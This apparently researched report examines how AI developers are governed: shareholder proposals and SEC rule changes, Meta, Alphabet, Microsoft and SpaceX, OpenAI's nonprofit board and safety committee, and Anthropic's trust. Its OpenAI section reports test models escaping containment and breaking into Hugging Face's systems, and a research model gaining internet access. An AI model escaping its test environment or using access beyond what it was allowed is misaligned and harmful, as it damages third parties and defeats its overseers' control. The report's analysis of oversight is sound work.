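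No proposal can pass at Meta without Zuckerberg's support. Even if every other voter had backed the proposal on AI data use, it would have won only 31 percent of the vote. His votes also decide director elections. John Elkann was one of two Meta directors who attended less than 75 percent of their board and committee meetings in 2025, but he kept his seat with 82.7 percent of the vote. Mr. CorpGov estimates that Elkann received only 44.6 percent of the votes Zuckerberg doesn't control.

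But none of the AI proposals in the table would have won a majority even if the founders' votes had been excluded. The other shareholders were willing to oppose the board on different subjects. An estimated 96 percent of them at Alphabet and 85 percent at Meta supported equal voting rights, and at Alphabet most of them seem to have voted against the executives' pay. They were much less interested in AI oversight, or less convinced by these particular proposals.

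Unequal votes have become common among new companies, and Anthropic is a recent example. In 2025, 41 percent of American stock market listings had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years. Lichtenberg (2026) reports these figures, from the finance professor Jay Ritter, in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Investors haven't necessarily suffered. Ritter found that technology companies with several classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points.

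Those figures measure returns to shareholders, not safety. Other shareholders could not stop a founder with secure control from delaying a dangerous model that investors wanted released at once, or from releasing it over everyone's objections.

### Whether a defeated proposal changes anything

A proposal that loses can still persuade a company, especially one without a controlling shareholder. At Microsoft, the 2025 proposal on human rights checks won more than 26 percent of the vote, and it is on the ballot again for 8 December 2026. It calls for an assessment of whether customers, such as military bodies, are misusing Microsoft's AI and cloud services to violate human rights. The filers now hold more than $300 million of Microsoft stock, compared with $80 million the year before. Their refiling suggests that Microsoft had not given them the assessment they wanted.

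The clearest change came from a proposal that never reached a vote. The NLPC asked Microsoft to preserve shareholders' right to file proposals in case federal rules changed. Microsoft agreed to preserve it through 2027, according to *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026). The agreement settled the proposal, according to *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026), and the NLPC has filed the same request at Oracle and Procter & Gamble. This shows that a filer can bargain with a company that would rather avoid a vote. However, Microsoft's concession concerned voting procedure, and a promise to hold back a model would be a much larger concession.

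Large investors can also follow up a vote in private. Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) Proxy filing summary* (2026) reports that Meta met more than 50 shareholders, who together held 40 percent of its shares, to discuss subjects including AI and young people's safety. A fund manager in one of those meetings could point out that a third of the votes Zuckerberg doesn't control backed a report on AI data, but nobody outside the meeting can check how Meta's executives replied.

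Support for repeated proposals doesn't always grow. The training data proposal at Alphabet received 12.3 percent of the vote in 2025 and 12.2 percent in 2026, and Alphabet's board still said its existing frameworks were sufficient.

### Getting a proposal onto the ballot

SEC Rule 14a-8 requires a company to include a shareholder's proposal in its proxy materials if the shareholder and the proposal qualify. The shareholder must have owned at least $2,000 of the company's stock for three years, $15,000 for two years, or $25,000 for one year. The teacher's twenty shares would be enough if they were worth at least $100 each and she had held them for three years.

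A company can exclude a shareholder proposal on several grounds, including that it deals with ordinary business. The timing of a product release is normally ordinary business, so a company could easily exclude a proposal to delay a particular model. This helps explain why shareholders' AI proposals seek reports and board oversight.

The rule also makes a proposal harder to repeat. If shareholders have voted on a subject once in the past five years, the company can exclude a new proposal on it unless the last one won at least 5 percent of the vote. The minimum rises to 15 percent after two votes and 25 percent after three. Founders' votes count in these percentages. If Zuckerberg opposed a proposal at Meta, it would need about 16 percent of the other votes at 2026 turnout to reach 5 percent overall, 48 percent to reach 15 percent and 81 percent to reach 25 percent.

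Alphabet could use these limits in 2027 to exclude the board oversight proposal, which won less than 5 percent of the vote, and the training data proposal, which won less than 15 percent on its second vote. The Alphabet analysis predicts that the training data proposal will qualify again, but it applies the 15 percent minimum only after three votes instead of two.

For decades, a company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal would ask the SEC's staff for a no-action letter, an informal assurance that the staff would not recommend enforcement if the company went ahead. The shareholder could send counterarguments. On 17 November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop responding to almost all such requests. Antweil, a lawyer at Baker Botts, reported that they cited limited resources and the large amount of guidance already available. Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updated Statement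 on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2026) explains that the staff still agreed to consider whether a proposal was a proper subject for shareholders under state law.

The staff dropped that exception as well on 14 August 2026. According to Debevoise's *SEC Ends Rule 14a-8 No-Action Review Process* (2026), a company must still notify the SEC and the shareholder when it plans to exclude a proposal, but the staff will no longer reply, even to say that they have no objection. *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*, by Keel, May and colleagues, describes this as the end of decades of informal guidance.

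The company now decides first whether its critics' proposals qualify. The risk of a lawsuit and bad publicity may deter a careful company from wrongly excluding one, but a shareholder with $2,000 of stock is unlikely to pay for a lawsuit over an advisory vote.

### The plan to end the federal rule

On 16 September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8. State law and each company's own governing documents would then determine whether a shareholder's proposal goes into the proxy materials. The public could comment until 20 November, according to Protect Shareholder Voice's *Don’t Let the SEC Silence Shareholders!*, a campaign against the plan. The rule was still in force in early December.

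The SEC objects to Rule 14a-8 mainly on legal grounds, as it now believes the rule exceeds the powers Congress gave the agency and intrudes on state law. In its fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), the SEC also argues on policy grounds that the rule forces it to make judgments about state law and has discouraged states and companies from developing their own arrangements. It adds that many of the original reasons for the rule have proved weak or matter less now.

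Recent votes partly support this case. Five of the ten shareholder proposals at Alphabet won less than 5 percent in 2026. Three of those five would have stayed below 5 percent even without Class B shares, so the founders' votes don't fully explain the low support. A Meta proposal on the company's use of H-1B work visas won 0.2 percent. Companies must print these proposals and reply to them, and other shareholders have to read them or pay someone else to read them.

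Supporters of the rule answer that nothing else gives ordinary shareholders a similar opportunity. Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors on sustainability, calls the rule the main way for shareholders to get written requests onto a company's ballot and argues that it leads to useful dialogue. As You Sow (2026), which files proposals for shareholders, notes that the federal rule dates from 1942. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform* calls it a cornerstone of American corporate governance and predicts that removing it would be destabilizing. James McRitchie, one of the two activists whose unanswered questions Schwartz-Ziv studied, has taken the dispute to Congress. His *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026), published on 1 December, gives campaigners arguments to put to members of Congress.

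A shareholder could still try to raise a proposal at the meeting itself, but the ballots of people who vote beforehand by proxy might not mention it. The SEC also wants to let management use its own judgment in voting more of those proxies on such proposals, although shareholders could withhold that permission for their own shares (*Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals*, 2026). Management could then vote against even a well-argued proposal with the proxies of people who had never heard the case for it.

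The SEC has also proposed that investors no longer be required or allowed to file notices of exempt solicitation, which they have used at Microsoft. An investor who wants to argue for a proposal without collecting proxies can currently file such a notice, and it appears among the company's SEC filings. Holders of more than $5 million in stock must file one if they send out written arguments. The supporters of the human rights proposal at Microsoft published their October 2026 statement this way. In October 2025, another shareholder used a notice to allege that Microsoft had excluded two proposals, and Microsoft responded within two days in *Additional Information Regarding 2025 Annual Shareholders Meeting* (2025).

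The main weakness in the SEC's case is that the people who run a company have a large say in which state's law applies to it, and a state that wants to attract companies has little reason to give shareholders rights that managers dislike. Some companies may voluntarily keep allowing shareholder proposals, as Microsoft has agreed to do for a time, but those least interested in hearing from shareholders would be the least likely to do this.

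### Texas and SpaceX

Texas already has stricter rules for shareholder proposals than the federal government. SpaceX moved its legal home there from Delaware in 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down Musk's 2018 pay package at Tesla. A SpaceX shareholder needs at least $1 million of stock, or 3 percent of the company, to force a vote on a proposal, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. The $1 million threshold is 500 times the federal minimum. Texas law also lets companies require six months' ownership and make the proponent solicit holders of at least 67 percent of the voting power. Musk holds more than half the votes at SpaceX, so a proponent would have to solicit him to reach 67 percent.

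A high minimum keeps out people who buy a few shares just to make a point. Large pension funds could easily meet the $1 million test, but the teacher and many small religious investors could not. Small shareholders can at least argue that the federal minimum in Rule 14a-8 still applies, but they will lose that argument if the SEC abolishes the rule.

Musk could then use his votes to oppose any proposal that reached the ballot. Only Class B shareholders can remove him as chief executive, chair or director, and he controls those votes. Pension fund overseers noted in a letter that, "as a mathematical matter", he would have to vote against himself to lose his job (Fortune, 2026). SpaceX set no expiry date for its unequal voting rights, whereas the Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) wants such rights to expire within seven years of a listing unless each class of shareholders votes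 to extend them.

SOC Investment Group told the SEC that SpaceX's listing documents left out the departure of xAI co-founders after SpaceX bought the AI developer in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). Knowing who has left would help outsiders judge whether an AI developer still has experienced people to test its models. A shareholder who thinks such an omission broke the law will have to take the claim to private arbitration. Levine, DiNapoli and Frost also warn in their *Letter to SpaceX* that Texas law lets companies require shareholders to own at least 3 percent of the stock to bring some lawsuits, a stake that would be worth billions of dollars at SpaceX.

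### Which directors oversee AI

Shareholders who can't question executives effectively have to rely on directors to do it. Listed developers assign this work in different ways and publish little about how directors do it.

Alphabet pointed to its Risk and Compliance Committee when shareholders asked about AI oversight. Quartr's *Alphabet (GOOG) Proxy filing summary* (2026) likewise presents the committee as part of stronger risk oversight. Alphabet discloses who sits on the committee and how often it meets. The committee met once in 2025, in the last three months of the year, when Google also released its Gemini 3 model. An outsider can't tell from those facts whether the committee discussed the release, saw any test results or had the power to delay it.

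Meta reorganized its board committees in 2025, creating an audit and privacy committee and a risk and strategy committee, neither of which has AI or safety in its name. Questions about dangerous models seem to belong with the risk and strategy committee, while the audit and privacy committee would cover much of the subject matter of the chatbot proposal. Microsoft has said that its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee oversees its responsible AI policies, so that committee divides its time between AI and several other large subjects.

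SpaceX's directors are under the least pressure to be independent. As a controlled company, SpaceX does not need an independent majority on its board or independent committees for nominations and pay. An independent director could still ask why xAI had released a Grok model before finishing its tests, but the board's chair is also the chief executive.

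## How far OpenAI's nonprofit board and safety committee check the company

The chair of the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. But the nonprofit's board failed to remove Sam Altman in 2023, and it is still unclear what managers told the SSC before OpenAI's models attacked another company in July 2026.

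### The firing and return of Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit board of six controlled all of OpenAI. Three members worked there: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors voted to fire Altman. The only reason they gave publicly was that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board".

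Some of their complaints concerned safety. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly misinformed it about the company's few formal safety processes. For example, according to *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, he told the board in late 2022 that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested the unreleased model in India without the panel's approval. The independent directors heard about it from an employee in a hallway, after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

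Sutskever described more of the board's evidence in an October 2025 deposition for *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit origins. At the independent directors' request, he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He kept the memo from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to shut the discussion down. He also testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

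More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. Within five days of removing him, the directors agreed to reinstate him, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined, including Bret Taylor, who now chairs the board.

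The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing. OpenAI published only a summary, which attributed it to a breakdown in trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development as causes. This is consistent with Toner's account, because a director can stop believing what managers tell her about safety without thinking any particular product is dangerous.

Fried and Reiter see the board's firing of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 as a warning about guardians whom investors can't remove, but the directors and the staff also lacked information. The directors depended on the chief executive for most of what they knew. When they stopped trusting him, they had to gather evidence in secret, and they then gave the staff almost no reason to support them.

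### What the attorneys general secured

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning the nonprofit into a separate charity with no control over the company. Attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters, could challenge the plan because attorneys general supervise charities. After they pressed OpenAI, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

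The table compares the three arrangements. It draws on *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the original plan. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

| | Before October 2025 | OpenAI's plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
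| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What does the nonprofit control? | The management of the business | Nothing | Safety and security decisions, and the appointment of directors |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | Only through those same powers |
| What is the nonprofit's stake? | About 2 percent, plus all profits above a cap | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26 percent, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

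The nonprofit therefore ended up with much less than it had before, though much more than OpenAI had offered. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on 27 October 2025, gives the details.

A special class of stock, Class N, gives the Foundation its power over OpenAI Group's directors. Only the Foundation can appoint directors, but Not For Private Gain found that the other stockholders share the right to remove them. A two-thirds vote can remove a director, though the other stockholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26 percent against a removal, about 90 percent of the remaining votes would have to favor it. The Foundation would also choose the replacement, so investors couldn't install a director of their own.

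Under the next commitment, when OpenAI Group's directors decide safety and security issues, they must consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This goes well beyond the balancing that public benefit corporations normally require. In the earlier example of a three-month delay that costs shareholders $5 billion, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore that loss.

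The duty doesn't cover other business decisions. Not For Private Gain criticized the omission of lobbying, for example, where profit and the mission could also conflict.

The SSC is supposed to make sure directors and managers keep to this duty. A contract gives it what the memorandum calls an effective approval right over OpenAI Group's safety and security actions. It can require precautions "up to and including halting the release of models", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. So the SSC doesn't have to accept the answer the chair gave the teacher in the first section, that managers had followed their policy.

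It is less clear whether the SSC can stop training or testing. The memorandum gives it oversight of model development as well as deployment, and a pause in testing could count as a precaution. But the memorandum's only example of a drastic measure is halting a release. The contract and a September 2024 board resolution set out the SSC's full powers, but neither document is public.

The chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) may not be a director of OpenAI Group, but the committee's other members may. The first chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He can attend all of OpenAI Group's board and committee meetings, and he receives the same safety information as its directors. When OpenAI put Kolter in charge in September 2024, the other members were D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, who all sit on OpenAI Group's board as well.

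In October 2025, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so if the Foundation's directors had used their power to remove that board, they would mostly have been removing themselves. The attorneys general required the Foundation to have a second nonprofit-only director within a year. They also required annual training for directors who sit on both boards on how their duties to each differ.

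The last major commitment requires OpenAI Group to publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates "its progress toward its mission". The memorandum doesn't specify what the report must contain, so OpenAI could presumably fill it with good news about medicine and education.

Only California can enforce the memorandum against OpenAI, and it would do so in a San Francisco court. OpenAI's leaders must meet regularly with the office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta and give 21 days' notice before weakening the Foundation's control. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings has a similar role. Delaware law makes her the representative of a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to her office.

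### Two delays and no pushback

The best evidence of how the SSC uses its powers is Kolter's testimony at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026), a September audit of the restructuring by lawyers at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, quotes the transcript. Kolter said there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back.

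An oversight body learned of a release in time to act, asked questions and changed the date, and its chair described this under oath. Nothing in the record of the listed developers is as strong.

The testimony leaves out which models the SSC delayed, for how long and why. A two-day wait for a missing document would fit Kolter's description as well as a two-month wait for a new safeguard. The lack of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee, or that it asked only for delays that caused them little trouble. The names of the two models and the lengths of the delays would help to settle this, and OpenAI could probably publish them without revealing any secrets.

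Still, the power to delay a model seems more usable than the power to fire the chief executive. In 2023 the board went straight to firing him, its most extreme sanction, and had to reverse the decision after about 700 employees threatened to resign. Employees are unlikely to do the same over a three-week delay, and the SSC can use this milder sanction repeatedly.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Management approves or rejects the recommendations, and the SSC oversees those decisions. The committee therefore usually sees a case that managers have already prepared and accepted.

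Taylor, who chairs both boards, also testified. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he answered that OpenAI Group is the part that "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain considers this a worrying sign that OpenAI's leaders have forgotten the nonprofit's duty of oversight. That may be too harsh, since the lawyer asked about research staff, and the nonprofit is not supposed to do research. But his answer suggests that the SSC has no researchers of its own to check what OpenAI Group tells it.

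### What the SSC knew before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had made the attack public.

The SSC could have reviewed any of several safety decisions that managers and staff made before the attack. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the sequence from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports. A team noticed odd behavior among the models in May but didn't understand its significance. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". After a related server failure on 4 July, OpenAI patched the problem and resumed the tests on 7 July.

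Part-time directors could not reasonably have been expected to spot in May what the company's own engineers had missed. The decisions of 27 June and 7 July are a fairer test, because by then staff knew that something had gone wrong and someone had to decide whether to carry on.

Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the SSC heard about any of this at the time. If nobody told the committee, its powers were useless when they mattered most. If managers did tell it, either it agreed to continue or it objected and they went ahead anyway. Each would be a serious failure with a different remedy, and the public can't tell which occurred.

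Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), has a right to everything that OpenAI Group's directors receive about safety, but they receive only what managers send them. If managers decide not to tell the board about a failed containment test, he won't receive that information through this right. The independent directors had the same problem in 2022, when they learned about the test in India in a hallway. The Foundation could demand more, because the memorandum also entitles it to reasonable help from OpenAI's employees, but it first has to know what to ask about. Requiring managers to tell the SSC within a day or two whenever a model escapes its test environment would be a simple fix.

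After the attack, OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation. As of mid-September, Kolter had said nothing publicly about the summer's incidents. OpenAI also didn't answer when TechCrunch asked for Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety, according to Сизов's (2026) translation of the story, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*.

OpenAI lost control of a model during a test. Anthropic and Meta disclosed or faced reports of similar incidents that summer, but Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's the most serious.

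### The pauses and the new safety rules

OpenAI then slowed down twice. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra, and that it was pausing some work on it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it attributed a wider slowdown to that finding and the Hugging Face incident. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described the company as pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. The largest training run restarted ten days later.

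The second pause was shorter but seems to have been broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes this pause and the safety rules that followed.

Stopping work risks handing an advantage to a competitor, so these pauses show that OpenAI's managers will sometimes give up time for safety.

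Whether the two pauses show accountability depends on who decided on them. OpenAI announced both as its own choices, and it isn't clear whether the SSC demanded them, approved them or heard about them afterwards. Altman favored going slower that month. At a staff meeting, he had raised the idea of a joint pause with rival developers (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). On 23 September, three days into the second pause, he told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Because he already wanted to slow down, the pauses are a poor test of whether the committee can do its job and make him pause against his wishes.

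The release of Astra is a better example. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the critical level, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating. The company released Astra within days. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the final say on such releases, so it presumably approved this one, about six weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

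The SSC may have had good reasons for its decision. OpenAI had added safeguards, and an early release could help defenders find flaws before attackers do. However, the *Preparedness Framework* did not yet specify what safeguards a critical model needs. OpenAI had promised to update it before any model reached that level but, according to Not For Private Gain, had not done so when it rated Astra critical. The SSC therefore had to judge the model against standards OpenAI was still writing. The public could learn a good deal about how strict the SSC is from even a short statement of its reasons.

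OpenAI has since become more systematic. On 28 September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training where models learn by trial and error. On 23 October, it described in *Securing our frontier model training environment* its stronger containment and its return to frontier training.

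The rules OpenAI published on 18 November cover a model from research through staff use to release, with a review before each new stage. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. A central system can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

That is fast, but the delay in July came from people not realizing that they needed to stop anything. The new reviews may do more for accountability than the switch, because they require someone to make a written case for going ahead at fixed points. If the SSC receives those documents, it will know much more about training than its power over releases guarantees. But OpenAI can change the rules on its own, since they are company policy and not part of its agreements with the attorneys general.

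### What the audit found

Not For Private Gain checked 20 of OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general against public information and found no outright breaches.

| Finding | Number of commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation appoints directors; the SSC can require delays |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The SSC's chair can observe board meetings; OpenAI's leaders meet the attorneys general |
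| Partially compliant | 1 | OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Directors consider only the mission on safety; the nonprofit gets the resources it needs; most directors are independent |
| Uncertain | 1 | Independent directors staff three board committees |
| Too early to say | 2 | A second nonprofit-only director; the annual report |

The largest group of commitments is "presumed compliant", which mostly means the auditors saw no sign of a problem but had no way to check. They could confirm compliance with only five of the 20 commitments.

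The three potential violations also rest partly on missing information. The auditors cite the Hugging Face attack and other incidents as reasons to doubt that directors consider only the mission. But an accident can come from carelessness, error or greed, so it doesn't show what the directors were considering. Proving a violation would require meeting minutes, emails or testimony about how they made a decision.

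The case that the Foundation lacks resources for oversight is stronger. The auditors found no public evidence that it has any staff to help it oversee OpenAI Group. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mainly for grantmaking, and still had no chief executive in September. The agreement under which OpenAI Group supplies people and services isn't public, so the SSC may be getting help that outsiders don't know about.

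If the safety committee lacks expert support, the Foundation bears much of the blame. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the Foundation's board makes the final decision about what support the Foundation reasonably requires, and OpenAI Group must provide it without charge. The Foundation could also afford to hire its own experts. It expects to invest at least $1 billion in its programs over a year, and twenty safety specialists at $500,000 each would cost $10 million, or 1 percent of that.

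How many of OpenAI's directors are independent is disputed and depends on who defines independence. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, but the auditors counted six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time as having commercial ties to the company or its market. For example, Taylor's company, Sierra, builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo's Quora is a major customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run Nubank and BNY, banks that are also customers. All six sit on OpenAI Group's nine-person board, so a strict definition would leave it with only three independent directors. The memorandum lets that board decide for itself whether a tie could compromise a director's judgment.

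Besides the directors' ties, the Foundation's own stake in OpenAI creates financial pressure. The stake is now worth close to $200 billion, and the Foundation will receive more shares if OpenAI's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this could bias the SSC towards speed. The Foundation would spend the money on charity, but that doesn't necessarily weaken the temptation, because a director could sincerely believe that a quick release will pay for cures.

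The auditors called OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 a "watered-down" version of its *Preparedness Framework* because it drops or softens several commitments. For instance, it applies mainly to models that OpenAI releases, not to those it uses internally. The *Frontier Governance Framework* presents the two documents as complementary. The new one addresses legal requirements, and the older one continues to cover the most serious risks, including where OpenAI's practice goes beyond the law. That explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't resolve the auditors' main concern, which is that California can fine OpenAI for breaking the newer framework while the stricter promises in the older one remain voluntary.

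OpenAI had also promised in August to update its *Preparedness Framework* and add safeguards. The auditors gave it credit for this but objected that the update should have come before the incident. The company disputed a watchdog's claim that it had broken California's AI safety law by releasing an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

### A new director, a missing report and a planned listing

Two of the commitments were not yet due when the auditors wrote. OpenAI met the first on 9 September, when Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked for the US government on testing advanced models. He remains a government adviser, but in that role he will recuse himself from model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI.

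The anonymous *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring's first year, says that Christiano's appointment came only six weeks before the deadline and looks like public relations. It also notes that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. The wording of the California agreement is also open to argument, because it calls for a "current" director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could mean one who was already there. Delaware's summary requires only two such directors in total, and the *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement.

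Whatever the motive, choosing Christiano makes the committee stronger. He helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback, so managers will find it hard to confuse him with technical detail. He is also worried about AI's risks. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he subjectively estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable.

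Christiano doesn't want anyone to treat his presence as an endorsement. He wrote that the world should judge OpenAI and other developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results". The SSC has so far given outsiders little to judge by that standard, apart from a few minutes of Kolter's testimony.

The annual report could have supplied some of the missing information. OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, so the first report should have appeared by about the end of October 2026, but there was no sign of one by early December. The memorandum doesn't set an exact date, and OpenAI might argue that it has until the end of the calendar year. The auditors had asked that the report explain when the SSC has delayed models, what managers told the committee before the Hugging Face attack, and what staff the committee has. OpenAI could answer most of this in a page or two.

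A stock market listing would test the structure again. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees in August that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner. The Foundation's special stock should keep its powers after a listing, because OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to create other shares that vote on directors. But the Foundation's board could give up that stock, and the attorneys general would have a right to advance notice but no automatic veto. The auditors want OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's contract would also survive a listing.

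If OpenAI's governance structure survives, a member of the public could buy shares in the company and perhaps ask about an unfinished safety test at its annual meeting. The Foundation would appoint all of OpenAI's directors, so this shareholder would have even less influence over the board than at Meta, where shareholders vote for directors but the founder can outvote them.

### OpenAI on the four tests

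**Access** is very narrow. Eleven people sit on the Foundation's board and fewer sit on the SSC. Members of the public can't attend meetings of either body or ask it questions. The attorneys general are the public's only representatives, and they meet OpenAI in private. Two of the eleven directors have no seat on the company's board, up from one in 2025.

The SSC has far better rights to **information** than any shareholder. It can see test results before a release, and its chair can sit in on the company's board meetings. But it relies on managers to recognize and report problems, and the events before the Hugging Face attack give some reason to doubt that they do. The committee would be a much more reliable check if it had a few experts of its own who could examine training and testing on their own initiative.

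The SSC is strongest at **questioning**. It can keep asking until it gets an answer, and its requests for more data have delayed model releases. OpenAI's managers can't release a model while the committee is still waiting for an answer, whereas the chair of a virtual shareholder meeting can skip a question. The main doubt is whether directors who also sit on OpenAI Group's board ask questions as tough as those Kolter and Christiano might ask.

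The SSC also passes the test of **consequences** for releases, since it has delayed at least two. Its powers over training and internal testing, where the worst known failure happened, are uncertain, and there is no public record of it using them. The Foundation can still replace OpenAI Group's directors, who can fire the chief executive, but after 2023 any board would hesitate to do that against the wishes of the staff. So the nonprofit can probably delay a release, but it may not be able to make the company change its plans if Altman and most of his employees refuse.

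## How far Anthropic's trust checks the company

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can choose most of the directors who oversee the company's managers. This power works more slowly than that of OpenAI's safety committee, which can hold back a model. The trust became entitled to choose a majority of the board in November 2024, but over the next two years, the directors it had chosen made up a majority for two months at most.

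On the first day of trading in Anthropic's shares, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who can say no when commercial interests conflict with the company's mission. The new structure that came with the listing divides that power among more parties than before. The trust shares it with the seven co-founders and, on at least one point, the employees, while public shareholders have almost none.

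### How the trust works

Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into its investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime Anthropic redesigned it with outside lawyers, who also looked for weaknesses in the plan. The committee became a purpose trust under Delaware law, with the same purpose as Anthropic.

The trust has room for five trustees. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after notifying the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees can serve any number of one-year terms. Outsiders can't nominate a trustee or vote one out.

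The trust's voting power comes from a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The trust held a thousand such shares until September 2026, when the company merged them into one. The share has no expiry date, according to Lichtenberg.

Anthropic (2026) describes the trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The check is indirect, since in 2023 the company expected its board, not the trustees, to make the most important decisions about advanced AI.

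### Who the trustees are

Of the first five trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remains. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Paul Christiano was also one of the five.

The trust's membership changed quickly in 2026. In January Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, but he was not among the trustees in late October. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in the summer, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. The fourth trustee was Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and one place was vacant.

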